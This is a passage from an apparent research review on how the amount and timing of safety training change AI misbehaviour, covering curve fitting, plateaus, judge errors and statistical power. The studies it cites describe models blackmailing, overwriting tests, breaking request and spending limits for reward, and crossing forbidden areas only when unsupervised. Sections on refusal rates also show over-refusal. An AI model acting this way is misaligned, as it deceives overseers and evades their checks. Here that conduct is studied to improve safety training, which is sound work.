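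The instructions for rewriting the prompts asked for less repetitive wording as well as more realism, so leaving out the rewriting probably made the prompts less varied. Without this step, misalignment rose only from about 1% to 2%, which was within the margin of error. Varied wording therefore seems to have contributed little, although varied situations might have contributed more.

*Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) comes closer to holding variety constant. Lowet and Kurzeja adapted Anthropic's method to produce two collections of advice conversations and stories, each with about 18,000 documents and 45 million tokens. The collections had similar length and diversity statistics, but one drew on Claude's constitution and the other on a handbook about careful work that didn't cover values. Lowet and Kurzeja used them for supervised training of small add-on modules for Qwen3.5-4B,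 with three seeds for each module.

Modules trained on the constitutional documents made the model more resistant to jailbreaks, and those trained on the handbook made it less resistant. Varied text therefore doesn't protect a model by itself, and adding varied but irrelevant environments might even weaken a model's safeguards. The experiment doesn't show whether less varied constitutional documents would have worked as well.

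In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, so the developer has to improve the tasks and the scoring instead. Scoring was a weak point in Anthropic's early attempts. Kutasov and colleagues selected near-copies using the preference model from their reinforcement learning, which scores responses by how good people would find them. The resulting training worked even less well than the set that had reached 15%. The researchers believe the preference model's scores were a poor guide to appropriate behaviour in such situations.

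Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of task quality in reinforcement learning. Their system normally checks each dilemma and its marking scheme for consistency, agreement with the principles and difficulty, and revises them until they pass. When they trained on the first drafts instead, misbehaviour on the test of blackmail, leaking and lethal harm was 20.3%, compared with 9.0% for the finished tasks. The entire increase came from blackmail, which rose from 26.7% to 61.0%. Sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests hardly changed. The drafts and finished tasks came from the same starting scenarios, so a difference in variety is unlikely to explain much of the increase.

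In a supervised version, the researchers varied how many pairs of tasks the system wrote for each of 935 starting scenarios. The misbehaviour rate was 9.8% with one pair per scenario, 1.1% with two, 3.3% with four and 3.8% with eight. Adding tasks to the same scenarios therefore helped at first, but going beyond two pairs did not lower the rate further. The researchers did not test more starting scenarios, which could have shown whether new situations would lower it.

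Better responses explain the result of Anthropic's broad audit less well than they explain the other results. The largest set of near-copies already had responses that reasoned about values. It did about as well as the advice set on the honeypots but worse on the audit. The kind of situation may therefore matter most on tests that are unlike the training, even if the responses matter most on tests that resemble it. But the advice responses had also gone through the additional rewriting against the constitution, so the two sets differed in their responses as well as their situations.

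Four training sets of equal size would separate the two explanations. Two would contain only near-copies of the test and two would contain a mixture of situations, with one set in each pair using ordinary responses and the other using rewritten ones. For reinforcement learning, the developer could replace the two kinds of response with first-draft and corrected marking schemes. The far tests would be the most informative, because models trained on Anthropic's near-copies and on its advice conversations had almost the same misalignment rate on the honeypots and differed only on the audit.

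## What happens when safety training is given more compute?

A developer who has chosen a set of safety environments still has to decide how much to train the model in them. They can give safety tasks a larger share of every training step, or keep the share the same and train for longer.

The beneficial-trait experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI ran for 200 steps with a 5% safety share, equivalent to ten full steps of safety training. Doubling either the number of steps or the safety share would double the compute spent on safety, so the two changes are easy to confuse.

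| Run | Safety training (steps' worth) | Ordinary training (steps' worth) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 steps, 5% safety | 10 | 190 |
| 200 steps, 10% safety | 20 | 180 |
| 400 steps, 5% safety | 20 | 380 |

Lengthening the run doubles the amount of ordinary training, while raising the share of safety training barely changes it. Ordinary training can also change behaviour, as it did in OpenAI's midtraining study, so the 400-step model needs its own 400-step baseline.

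A longer run also needs more tasks, and a developer without new ones will have to repeat old ones. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that when training used only a random fifth of the data, with nothing else changed, models that learned from checkable answers improved faster on the training tasks but did worse on held-out ones. Longer safety training on a fixed set of environments could likewise keep lowering misbehaviour on near tests after it has stopped helping on far ones.

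### Share and length in one experiment

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) varied the share and the length separately, but for tasks that reward misbehaviour. In one kind of task, the model Qwen3.5-4B had to complete jobs using its own computation and requests to an outside service. The instructions limited the number of requests, but the model could exceed the limit, and the reward counted only the work done. In a "conflict" task, breaking the limit earned more than any permitted strategy could. The ordinary version allowed enough requests to remove the conflict. A second kind of task was similar but limited spending instead of requests.

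The table shows how often the trained models broke the limit and profited from it on new tasks.

| Training | Request limit | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|
| 25% conflict tasks | 18.8% | 25.0% |
| 100% conflict tasks, same amount of training | 81.3% | 37.5% |
| 25% conflict tasks, continued to 128 updates | 97.9% | 83.3% |

A low share of conflict tasks seems only to have delayed the cheating, and the ordinary tasks mixed in with them gave no visible protection. The 25% mix looks fairly harmless in the first two rows, but with more training the model on that mix broke the limits more often than the model on the 100% mix had. By then it had trained on 256 tasks, about 64 of them conflict tasks. The 100% model in the second row had also trained on 64 tasks, so the two had probably trained on about the same number of conflict tasks.

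If safety training works the same way, a 5% share might achieve as much as a 20% share in a long enough run. This is far from certain, because each row describes one model and 48 attempts per kind of task, and a model may learn to take a rewarded shortcut more easily than it learns to refrain from one.

### OpenAI's 5% experiment

Jagadeesh and colleagues studied safety training more directly, with unusually good controls. A language model wrote the training conversations from descriptions of 15 traits and 12 domains, including law, education and engineering. One trait is corrigibility, which means accepting correction or shutdown. Another is pursuing a goal without quietly breaking the rules that make the task legitimate. The conversations involved competing values, uncertain facts or pressure from the user, so that a model could not score well by always refusing or simply agreeing.

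On new conversations covering seven of the traits, the average score was 0.406 for the compute-matched baseline and 0.607 for the trait-trained model. Scores on each of the seven traits rose by between 0.14 and 0.24. This test was similar to the training, while the broader result, repeated in the first row below, came from independent tests. The other rows show models that also used 5% of their compute on special data, but with a different choice of conversations or a different reward.

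| Conversations in the 5% | Reward | Tests | Result against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| All domains | Beneficial traits | 53 independent tests | Better on 44, by 9.1 points on average over all 53; 30 significant gains, 3 significant losses |
| All except health and science | Beneficial traits | Health and mental health | Gains similar to those of the first model |
| Health only | Beneficial behaviour | 19 tests outside health | Better on 17, by 11.3 points on average over all 19; 14 significant gains, 1 significant loss |
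| All domains | General helpfulness | 10 representative tests | No significant gain |

The health-only model is the best evidence that the effect can extend to unfamiliar situations. Its training contained no special coding data, yet its score on a test of reward hacking in impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400 (higher is better). Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. A smaller gain on a general misalignment test, from 0.840 to 0.877, could easily be due to chance.

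Training on a single domain was therefore enough for broad improvement, which is some evidence that safety training doesn't have to cover every kind of situation. Variety may still help. The 11.3-point average for the health-only model and the 9.1-point average for the all-domain model come from different sets of tests, so they don't show which choice of conversations worked better.

The model rewarded for general helpfulness comes close to the placebo arm described earlier. It trained on the same conversations as the first model but was scored on helpfulness and instruction-following. It did not significantly outperform the baseline on any of the ten tests, whereas the model rewarded for beneficial traits did on seven. Exposure to difficult ethical conversations was apparently not enough, and most of the improvement came from the scoring. Rewarding general helpfulness could encourage a model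 to please users at the expense of honesty, so it isn't a neutral reward, but shuffled scores would have been harder to fit into a realistic training run.

### Did the model behave better or refuse more?

The trait-trained model also refused more often, which could account for part of its improvement. On requests that neither model refused, Jagadeesh and colleagues found that the trait-trained model scored higher on 19 of 20 tests, by 0.110 on average, and that 14 of the gains were significant.

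However, seven of those 20 tests measure the trained traits themselves. The average gain was about 0.20 on those seven and only 0.06 on the other 13, where gains ranged from 0.218 for reward hacking in impossible coding tasks to almost nothing for scheming.

Jagadeesh and colleagues took their scheming test from a 2025 study of anti-scheming training by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, which compared models before and after that training and so also covers only two amounts of training. Across all responses, misbehaviour on this test fell from 68.0% for the baseline to 39.4% for the trait-trained model. Among requests that neither model refused, the two models scored 0.549 and 0.551. If both comparisons used the same scenarios and scoring, the whole improvement came from scenarios in which at least one model refused. Refusing to take part in a scheme may well be the right response, but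 a developer would want to know that the model's behaviour was otherwise unchanged.

On a test of emotional reliance on the model, the trait-trained model scored a perfect 1.000, up from 0.825, but it refused 40% of the requests, compared with 7% for the baseline. Those refusals may not help someone in distress.

Another possibility is that the trait-trained model had become better at recognising tests. But it also did better on 14 of the 16 tests built from real usage, which give fewer signs of being tests, although its gains there were smaller.

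The experimenters also checked whether the model had learned to hide its misbehaviour. They had a monitoring model read its reasoning and messages in three tests, then multiplied the share of bad cases the monitor caught by the share of good cases it correctly cleared. This product rose from 0.740 to 0.907 on the scheming test and changed little or improved slightly on the other two, so by this measure the trait-trained model was no harder to monitor.

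One of the three was a version of the impossible coding test, on which the two models misbehaved at similar rates (49.7% and 47.3%). This is hard to reconcile with the large improvement on the main version of the test. The discrepancy may come from the setup or the scoring, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on a single reward-hacking result.

### What a curve over one run can show

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested the models repeatedly during the 200 steps. The resulting score curves are dose-response curves only in a limited sense, because the trait-trained model's safety training and ordinary training increase together. Halfway through the run, it has done five steps' worth of safety training and 95 steps' worth of ordinary training. Both amounts have doubled by the end, so its curve alone can't separate their effects.

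The gap between the safety-trained model's curve and the baseline's is more informative. If the gap opens early and then stays the same, the second half of the safety training added little on that test. If it is still widening at the last step, that suggests the training stopped too early. If the curves cross, which model looks better depends on when the developer stops training. Nearly all of the study's detailed numbers are for the final step, and a final score isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

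Even a clear curve shows only one training run, measured at different checkpoints. Early luck can raise the score at every later checkpoint, so twenty checkpoints provide much less information than twenty separate runs. Scores can also fluctuate between checkpoints. In *SafeBranch* (2026), which trained agents to act safely in simulated physical environments, one method's safety score dipped at step 70 and peaked at step 90. The experimenters tested each checkpoint on only 32 tasks, so one more failure lowers the score by about 3 points, and they did only one training run per method. They also used those 32 tasks to choose the best checkpoint, which probably inflates its score.

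The same agents completed fewer tasks when training went on too long. With the full method, the safest checkpoint was at step 30, and task success had fallen to 31% by step 150. A developer who plots only the safety score would miss this decline.

### One dose and an unknown number of runs

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested only one nonzero amount of safety training. A modest extension of their experiment would train three models for 200 steps, with safety training making up 1%, 5% and 20% of the total, and a fourth model for 800 steps with a 5% share. The 20% model and the 800-step model would each get 40 steps' worth of safety training. Comparing each with a baseline trained for the same number of steps would show whether safety training works better concentrated or spread out. Including the two baselines, the extension would take six runs, not counting repeats.

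The paper and its appendices don't state how many times the team trained each model. The error bars are standard errors over test samples, so they don't include variation between training runs.

One capability result shows why this is a problem. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering, the trait-trained model solved 30.5% of the tasks and the baseline 23.4%. OpenAI reasonably presents this as evidence that the safety training did not damage capability. But the trait-trained model had slightly less ordinary training, and conversations about honesty and risk don't obviously teach a model to fix software. More careful habits may have helped with the code, or the two training runs may have turned out differently by chance. If chance explains the coding gain, it could also explain an alignment gain of 7 points. The p-value for the coding result (below one in a billion) doesn't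 rule this out, because it only accounts for chance in the test, not for differences between training runs.

Other reinforcement learning experiments show that a method can work in one run and fail in another. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, the experimenters rewarded models for giving risky advice and tried to stop the misbehaviour from spreading to other situations. They tested several sets of documents and a method that changed the training prompts instead. Only one of these, a set of documents, worked in every run.

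The additional models in OpenAI's study offer some reassurance. Three models rewarded for good conduct improved on most of their tests, while the model rewarded for general helpfulness did about as well as the baseline. If all five models had taken the same test, those three would have had a one in ten chance of getting the top three scores by luck. They took different tests, so this figure doesn't apply exactly, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

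### Does the improvement survive attempts to undo it?

Jagadeesh and colleagues told both models to play a bad medical adviser and scored them on five health and mental-health tests. The baseline's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336. When told to be a careful and helpful adviser instead, both models improved by about 0.09. At least on these tests, the trait-trained model was therefore harder to push towards bad advice but just as easy to push towards good advice.

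They then fine-tuned models on bad medical advice to see how far the damage would spread. On three tests of general alignment, the trait-trained model's score fell by an average of 0.10, and a comparison model's fell by 0.36. The comparison model had not been through any reinforcement learning, so this difference is only limited evidence for the trait training. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the model the same resistance. Fine-tuning the compute-matched baseline on the same advice would have tested that.

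### When more optimisation doesn't find the safe behaviour

More compute helps only if the reward favours good conduct and the model behaves well often enough to learn from it. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, show what can happen otherwise. They trained Qwen2.5 models on text versions of four AI Safety Gridworlds, which are small maps designed for safety research. On two of the maps, they trained the models only on a visible reward and used a hidden score to record whether the models behaved as intended, so these runs were not safety training.

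On the first map, a short route to the goal crosses a forbidden area. Crossing it always lowers the hidden score, but lowers the visible reward only when a supervisor is present. The second map is a boat race, where the model is supposed to complete laps but can also collect points by moving back and forth over one arrow.

| Map and model size | Visible reward, before and after | Hidden score, before and after | Highest hidden score (approximate) |
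|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, 7 billion parameters | −50 → 25 | −56 → 10 | 40 |
| Supervisor, 14 billion | −63 → 40 | −63 → 25 | 40 |
| Boat race, 7 billion | −24 → 22 | −23 → 0 | 45 |
| Boat race, 14 billion | −35 → 22 | −29 → 0 | 45 |

The scores after training are approximate. Those in the first row come from two of three runs, because the third stalled. The two larger runs ended before fully converging.

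Çağatan and Zhao's figures show that optimising the visible reward improved hidden safety, although they write that it fails to do so. Hidden safety improved because the untrained models did very badly at everything, but it stayed well below the maximum, and the two scores diverged.

They attribute this to a failure of exploration. A language model can interpret enough of the map to find a rewarding shortcut almost immediately. When the algorithm compares attempts, the shortcut scores higher than the less efficient alternatives, so training makes it more common before the model has tried the safe route. Neither scoring individual moves nor showing the model more of its own history solved the problem. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut, and a small bonus for randomness had no effect on it. A bonus ten times larger made the model's output incoherent.

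This can't be the whole explanation, because even if the models had found the safe behaviour, the visible reward would have done little to favour it. In the boat race, a much larger model that had not trained on the map completed proper laps and earned a visible reward of about 24, hardly more than the 22 for going back and forth. On the supervisor map, the 14-billion-parameter model's visible reward came close to the maximum, which would be difficult if the model were still being penalised under supervision. It had probably learned to go round the forbidden area when supervised and to cross it otherwise, and more training on the same reward would only have reinforced that behaviour.

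A third map is a better example of failed exploration, because its visible reward and safety score are the same. The model has to cross an island without stepping into water. Models with up to 7 billion parameters mistook water for the goal, since reaching either one ends the attempt. Walking into the water quickly also lost fewer points than wandering, so training reinforced it. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the real goal, but other runs did not. An accurate safety reward can therefore fail too, if the model rarely or never does what the reward is meant to reinforce.

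A longer run is a poor remedy when the model rarely tries the safe behaviour. Suppose it does so once in a million attempts. A run of 16,000 episodes then has a 1.6% chance of including the behaviour at all, and ten times as much training raises this to only 15%. If the model tries it once in a thousand attempts, the original run will contain about 16 examples to reward. Showing the model some good examples beforehand may take much less compute than extending the run. In *SafeBranch*, agents that started with supervised training reached their best checkpoint at step 30, while those that did not reached theirs at step 90, although this too comes from single runs.

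The same mechanism can also improve safety. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* compared models of similar size with and without earlier safety training, in an environment that rewarded harmful behaviour. The models without this training learned to exploit the environment, while the safety-trained models exploited it little or not at all. The paper attributes this to safety training having made harmful behaviour too rare for the later training to reinforce.

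### The size and timing of a penalty

A developer can also strengthen safety training without changing its share or length, by penalising misbehaviour more heavily. Shen subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the model broke a rule at any point in a task. For the best strategy to be an honest one, the penalty has to satisfy

penalty > best reward with a violation − best reward without one

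If cheating earns a reward of up to 0.9 and honest work up to 0.7, a penalty of 0.1 still leaves cheating ahead by 0.1. Additional compute would then teach the model to cheat more reliably. More training would push the model towards honest work only if the penalty were large enough to make honesty the better strategy, as a penalty of 0.3 would be.

On the tasks with a request limit, the untrained model broke a rule in 27.1% of attempts. Training on the work alone raised this to 75.0%, while training with a penalty of 1 lowered it to 8.3%. The penalised model also did more work than the untrained one when it had permission to use more requests. On unfamiliar tasks where a rule or an approval changed partway through, it finished the job without a violation in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 67.2% for the untrained model and 53.1% for the one trained without a penalty.

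The penalty did much less for a model that had already learned to cheat. Shen took a model trained on the work alone and continued its training with and without the penalty. On tasks with a request limit, the version without the penalty broke a rule in 44 of 48 attempts, and the version with it in 34 (71%). When training with the penalty began from an untrained model, the rate was 8.3%, but those experiments used a different set of tasks, so the comparison is rough. The difference is still large enough that anyone plotting misbehaviour against safety compute should record when in the run the safety training took place.

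## When has a curve really flattened?

In the invented example, the model misbehaved 4% of the time with both 40 and 160 safety environments. A flat stretch like this can have several causes, and only some of them mean that more safety training would be wasted, but a developer who sees it may well cancel the next order of environments.

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Under this recipe, training has taught the model all it can | Change the scoring or the algorithm instead of the dose, and see whether the rate moves |
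| The new environments repeat the old ones | Replace some of them with a different kind, keeping the total the same |
| The test has reached its floor | Use a harder test that the most heavily trained model still sometimes fails |
| The sample is too small to show a further fall | Calculate the largest fall that the results still allow |
| The judge's errors set the level | Have people read the flagged transcripts at the flat end of the curve |

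### Checking the causes

The level at which a curve flattens depends on the training recipe as well as the model. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, so their curves show capability and higher is better. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% of problems solved to 61%. Most of the other changes they tried affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling but barely moved the ceiling. A developer whose safety curve has flattened could therefore gain more from fixing the recipe than from buying more environments.

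A curve can flatten because new training examples repeat the old ones. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to teach a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. With anywhere from 1,000 to 1,800 safety examples, the model also refused 12% to 13% of harmless requests that looked dangerous. When they kept the total at 1,800 but used 1,200 safety examples and 600 examples of answering such harmless requests, this over-refusal fell to 4.0%, while unsafe responses rose from 0.70% to 1.45%.

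A test reaches its floor when the model almost never fails it. *SafeMol* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used supervised training to make a chemistry model refuse to explain how to produce hazardous substances. Before this training, the model gave a usable procedure for 66% of harmful requests that included the molecule's structure and 38% of those that did not. Afterwards, both figures were zero. Attack success levelled off at around 2,000 of the 3,052 training samples, but a rate that close to zero has almost no room to fall, even if further training makes the model safer.

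The SafeMol test has 322 items, and the reported percentages imply that only about 100 are harmful requests. By the rule of three, no successes in 100 attempts is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The main results are averages over five seeds, which reduces the effect of chance in training, but the models from all five seeds are tested on the same few requests. The zero rate of later Claude models on the original blackmail test has a similar limitation, because the test can't measure any further improvement.

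The SafeMol model's refusals kept changing as the number of samples grew. It tended to refuse fewer legitimate questions about hazardous molecules but more requests for ordinary laboratory procedures. Before safety training, it refused none of these procedure requests. With the full training set, it refused 10.7% of them when the structure was included and 15.6% when it was not. Samples beyond the first 2,000 could therefore still do harm even though they no longer produced a measurable benefit.

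When samples are small, the usual significance test can easily miss a real fall in misbehaviour. The developer should instead choose the smallest reduction that would justify more training, say 1 percentage point, and check whether the results rule out a fall that large.

With 8 incidents in 200 trials at both doses, the difference has a standard error of about 2 points. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the reduction is 1.645 standard errors, or 3.2 points, so the true rate might have fallen by most of its original value. If both true rates are 4%, the developer needs about 4,700 trials per model for an 80% chance of ruling out a 1-point reduction.

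Judge errors are the easiest cause to check, because a plateau at a low rate produces few enough flagged transcripts to read by hand. If most of them contain no misbehaviour, the plateau mainly reflects the judge's false positives. The developer should repeat this check at every dose of safety training. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that a judge's accuracy before training was a poor guide to its accuracy after a model had been trained against it.

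### Three common shapes

Fitting a formula to the curve can help estimate where it will level off. In the formulas below, *d* is the dose, *r*₀ is the misbehaviour rate without safety training, and *c* is the floor that the rate approaches. The other letters are fitted parameters.

| Shape | Misbehaviour rate at dose *d* | How the excess above the floor shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay | *c* + (*r*₀ − *c*) × e^(−*d*/*k*) | By the same share with each additional batch of fixed size |
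| Power law with a floor | *c* + *a* × *d*^(−*b*) | By the same share with each doubling of the dose |
| Sigmoid, or Emax curve | *c* + (*r*₀ − *c*) / (1 + (*d*/*d*₅₀)^*h*) | Slowly or quickly at first, depending on *h*, then like a power law |

In the sigmoid, *d*₅₀ is the dose that achieves half of the possible reduction, and *h* sets how abrupt the reduction is. Pharmacologists use the same formula for drugs and call it the Emax curve, after the maximum effect.

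The difference between the first two shapes matters a lot to a buyer. Suppose the rate with 40 environments is 3 points above its floor. If every additional 40 environments halve this excess, as in exponential decay, it falls to 0.4 points with 160 environments and practically zero with 640. If every doubling of the number of environments halves it, as in a power law, it is 0.75 points with 160 environments and still 0.2 points with 640.

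A power law can look like a plateau when plotted on a linear dose axis. In *ContraSafe-VL*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model that reads images and text on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without reinforcement learning in environments. The model had already had supervised training on 20,000 examples from the same dataset, so the first column shows only the second part of its safety training. The middle column is 100 minus their safety score.

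| Preference pairs | Unsafe responses | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.10% | 4.06% |
| 5,000 | 8.65% | 5.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.79% | 7.02% |
| 20,000 | 4.15% | 8.86% |
| 30,000 | 3.27% | 8.46% |
| 50,000 | 3.60% | 7.21% |
| 53,101 (all) | 3.11% | 6.26% |

Most of the gain comes by 20,000 pairs, and Wu and colleagues conclude that returns diminish after that. This is true of the gain per pair, but the proportional reduction per doubling of the data fell only slightly. Each doubling removed about 22% of the remaining unsafe responses between 1,000 and 20,000 pairs, and about 19% between 20,000 pairs and the full set.

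This calculation depends heavily on the last data point. The final two models had nearly the same amount of data, yet their unsafe rates differ by half a percentage point. If the experiment had ended at 50,000 pairs, the second figure would have been 10% per doubling instead of 19%. So we can't tell from the table whether the safety curve had flattened. The table does show that 20,000 pairs would have been a poor place to stop, because over-refusal was highest there and fell by almost a third as the remaining data was added.

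### Why a good fit proves little

A long enough run lets researchers test their choice of formula. Khatri and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) and measured its success on 1,000 held-out problems every 100 steps. They then fitted curves to the first half of the run and compared the predicted ceilings with the model's later results.

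| Part of the run used for fitting | Ceiling from a power law | Ceiling from a sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 100% | 64.5% |
| 5,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 74% | 64.5% |

The model actually levelled off at around 65%. This is good evidence for the sigmoid in that setting and a reason to be cautious about the power law, whose predicted ceiling moved by 26 points when Khatri and colleagues left out a small part of the data. But the held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the model was tested only on problems similar to those it was trained on.

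They also trained three models separately with the same recipe and found that the estimated ceiling varied by up to 1.5 points either way. They suggest a margin of error of 2 points, which is small for a success rate of 65% but would mean a range of 2% to 6% for a misbehaviour rate of 4%. The variation would probably be smaller at such low rates, but a developer would need repeated runs to find out.

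Even very large amounts of data may not identify a curve's exact shape. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed group, tracked AI agents as they used feedback to improve their work on 134 long tasks, without further training. Four different S-shaped formulas fitted the average scores across tasks almost equally well, with typical errors between 0.390 and 0.404 points on a 100-point scale. One of the four includes exponential decay as a special case. A straight line against the logarithm of time fitted clearly worse, with a typical error of 0.717. On single tasks, long plateaus sometimes ended in abrupt breakthroughs that did not show in the smooth average. A developer who follows one honeypot could easily mistake such a plateau for the end of progress.

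A typical safety experiment has far fewer points, such as four models trained on 0, 10, 40 and 160 environments. The sigmoid has four adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through almost any four steadily falling rates. The other two shapes have three each, and the power law can't be fitted to the model with no safety training, because it gives an infinite rate at a dose of zero. With so few points, a near-perfect fit is close to guaranteed and provides almost no evidence that the formula is right.

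### Seven models and 14 failures

Li and colleagues tested more amounts of safety data than most studies. To decide how large their dataset should be, they trained seven models, each on a different number of safety examples from 600 to 1,800, and tested each model on 2,000 harmful prompts. Another model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, judged the responses.

| Safety examples | Unsafe rate | Unsafe responses out of 2,000 | Over-refusal (500 prompts) |
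|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.75% | 55 | 11.4% |
| 800 | 1.85% | 37 | 11.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.00% | 20 | 13.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.85% | 17 | 12.0% |
| 1,400 | 0.80% | 16 | 12.2% |
| 1,600 | 0.70% | 14 | 12.4% |
| 1,800 | 0.70% | 14 | 12.2% |

They conclude that the model has essentially converged after 1,000 examples and that adding more does little for safety. That was a reasonable reading for choosing a small dataset, but the evidence that the curve had flattened rests on very few failures. Between 1,000 and 1,800 examples, the number of unsafe responses fell by 30%, from 20 to 14. The unsafe-response rate at 1,800 examples has a 95% interval from about 0.4% to 1.2%. If the two results are treated as independent, the true reduction could have been as large as 0.8 percentage points, most of the 1% rate that remained at 1,000 examples.

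If another batch of examples had halved the final failure rate of 0.7%, a test of this size would have detected the change only about a third of the time. The judge may also have made mistakes. If it had flagged seven harmless responses out of 2,000, half of the final 14 failures would be false alarms. Someone could check all 14 in a few minutes.

Very different curves fit these numbers. The table below uses three, each giving a percentage as a function of the number of examples, *n*. The power law, 1.29 × (*n*/1,000)^(−1.4), has no floor. The sigmoid, 0.3 + 12/(1 + (*n*/300)²), has a floor of 0.3%. The exponential, 0.65 + 17.6 × 2^(−*n*/200), has a floor of 0.65%.

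| Safety examples | Measured | Power law | Sigmoid | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.75% | 2.64% | 2.70% | 2.85% |
| 1,000 | 1.00% | 1.29% | 1.29% | 1.20% |
| 1,400 | 0.80% | 0.81% | 0.83% | 0.79% |
| 1,800 | 0.70% | 0.57% | 0.62% | 0.68% |
| 5,000 | – | 0.14% | 0.34% | 0.65% |
| 20,000 | – | 0.02% | 0.30% | 0.65% |

All three curves fit the seven measurements to within chance. Their largest miss is at 1,000 examples, where they predict between 24 and 26 unsafe responses and the model gave 20. But at 20,000 examples, the highest prediction is more than 30 times the lowest. If the exponential is right, the developer should stop buying data now, but if the power law is right, more data could make unsafe responses very rare.

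At 1,800 examples, the power law and the exponential differ by only about 0.1 points, so telling them apart by testing the existing models further would take tens of thousands of prompts. Training one new model on 5,000 examples would distinguish the curves much better. On the same 2,000 prompts, the power law predicts about 3 unsafe responses, the sigmoid 7 and the exponential 13. A single model could still mislead because of chance in its training, but the next dose should clearly be well beyond the apparent plateau, not between two points on it.

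The 2,000 test prompts came from the same dataset as the training examples, so they resembled what the model had been trained on. In a separate experiment in the same paper, Li and colleagues trained two models, each once on 2,400 random examples from this dataset and once on all of its roughly 19,000, then tested them on six sets of harmful requests from elsewhere. With the larger training set, the Llama model's average unsafe rate fell only from 2.3% to 2.0%, but Qwen3.5-9B's fell from 5.1% to 2.8%, and from 6.8% to 2.3% on one set of jailbreaks. The plateau at 1,000 examples therefore did not hold for a different model on tests less like the training data. Qwen's average over-refusal rate on five tests also rose, from 35% to 40%.

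With another dataset, WildJailbreak, increasing the number of examples from 2,400 to 262,000 left Qwen's average unsafe rate at about 10%. The average stayed flat because changes on the six evaluation sets cancelled out. The rate fell on two sets, in one case from 17.1% to 12.6%, and rose on the other four.

More examples also meant more updates, as in the experiment by Guan and colleagues, so these plateaus may reflect the amount of training as well as the number of examples.

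### Training for longer

The most direct way to find out whether a curve has flattened is to continue the run. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), which again concerns capability, fitted two formulas to the first 200 steps of two reinforcement learning runs: a sigmoid, which has a ceiling, and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which rises for ever. Both fitted closely and were often almost indistinguishable. The runs then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The run that used only mathematics kept rising roughly along the line, while the run that mixed mathematics with coding bent towards a ceiling. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics, which suggests that developers should be especially careful about extrapolating results on far tests.

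Other researchers treat fitted ceilings with similar caution. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used the straight line because most of its runs were too short to identify a ceiling reliably. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) checked its fitted curve by randomly deleting half of the data points, and the estimated ceiling varied by only 1.1%. The paper still describes such curves as a supplement to long runs, not a substitute. Deleting random points shows that no single measurement determines the fit, but the remaining points still cover the whole run. Khatri and colleagues used a harder test, deleting the last half of the points and trying to predict them.

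Wong and colleagues extended their runs to check whether misbehaviour itself had plateaued. They used reinforcement learning to train the small model Qwen3-4B on coding problems, in an environment where it could get full marks by overwriting the tests. They trained ten models per condition for 400 steps each. Without monitoring, all ten learned to cheat when the problems were hard, but only six did when many were easier. Cheating also started about 70 steps later on the easier set.

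This delay meant that the easier problems may have only postponed the cheating, and that the four honest models would have started soon after step 400. Wong and colleagues therefore continued all the runs on the easier set to 800 steps, but did not have the budget to extend the others. Rates of cheating on the held-out test were nearly identical, with no significant change.

It is a good check, and few studies of misbehaviour include one. But it is less conclusive than it may appear, because only four models were still honest and could have started cheating. If each had a 50% chance of starting to cheat during the extra steps, all four would have stayed honest about 6% of the time. Stopping too soon is a real risk, since the model Shen trained on 25% conflict tasks cheated far more often once its training continued.

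Extending every run would double the compute an experiment needs, but the developer can usually extend only the runs at the dose the decision depends on. The compute-matched baseline needs the same extra steps. The developer should also fix the length of the extension in advance, because anyone who keeps training until the curve looks flat will eventually find a stretch that is flat by chance.

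## When does more training make behaviour worse?

A developer who extends a training run to check whether misbehaviour has levelled off may find that it starts to rise again. Misbehaviour can also keep falling on the test the developer is watching while it rises elsewhere. Several things can cause these increases, and a measurement that detects one cause may miss the others.

### Training beyond what the judge can measure

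A marking scheme for honesty is a proxy, a stand-in that the training program can compute. Early in training, a model can usually raise its score most easily by being more honest, but later it may be easier to exploit the scheme's mistakes.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Collecting enough human judgements of quality would have cost too much, so they used a reward model (a model that scores responses) with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its comparisons of pairs of responses. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the scores from both the proxy and the large reward model. The large model's score, which they call the gold score, rose at first and later fell.

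They measured how far training had moved the model by its KL divergence, which compares the probabilities it gives to responses before and after. With *d* as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score from reinforcement learning followed

gain = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

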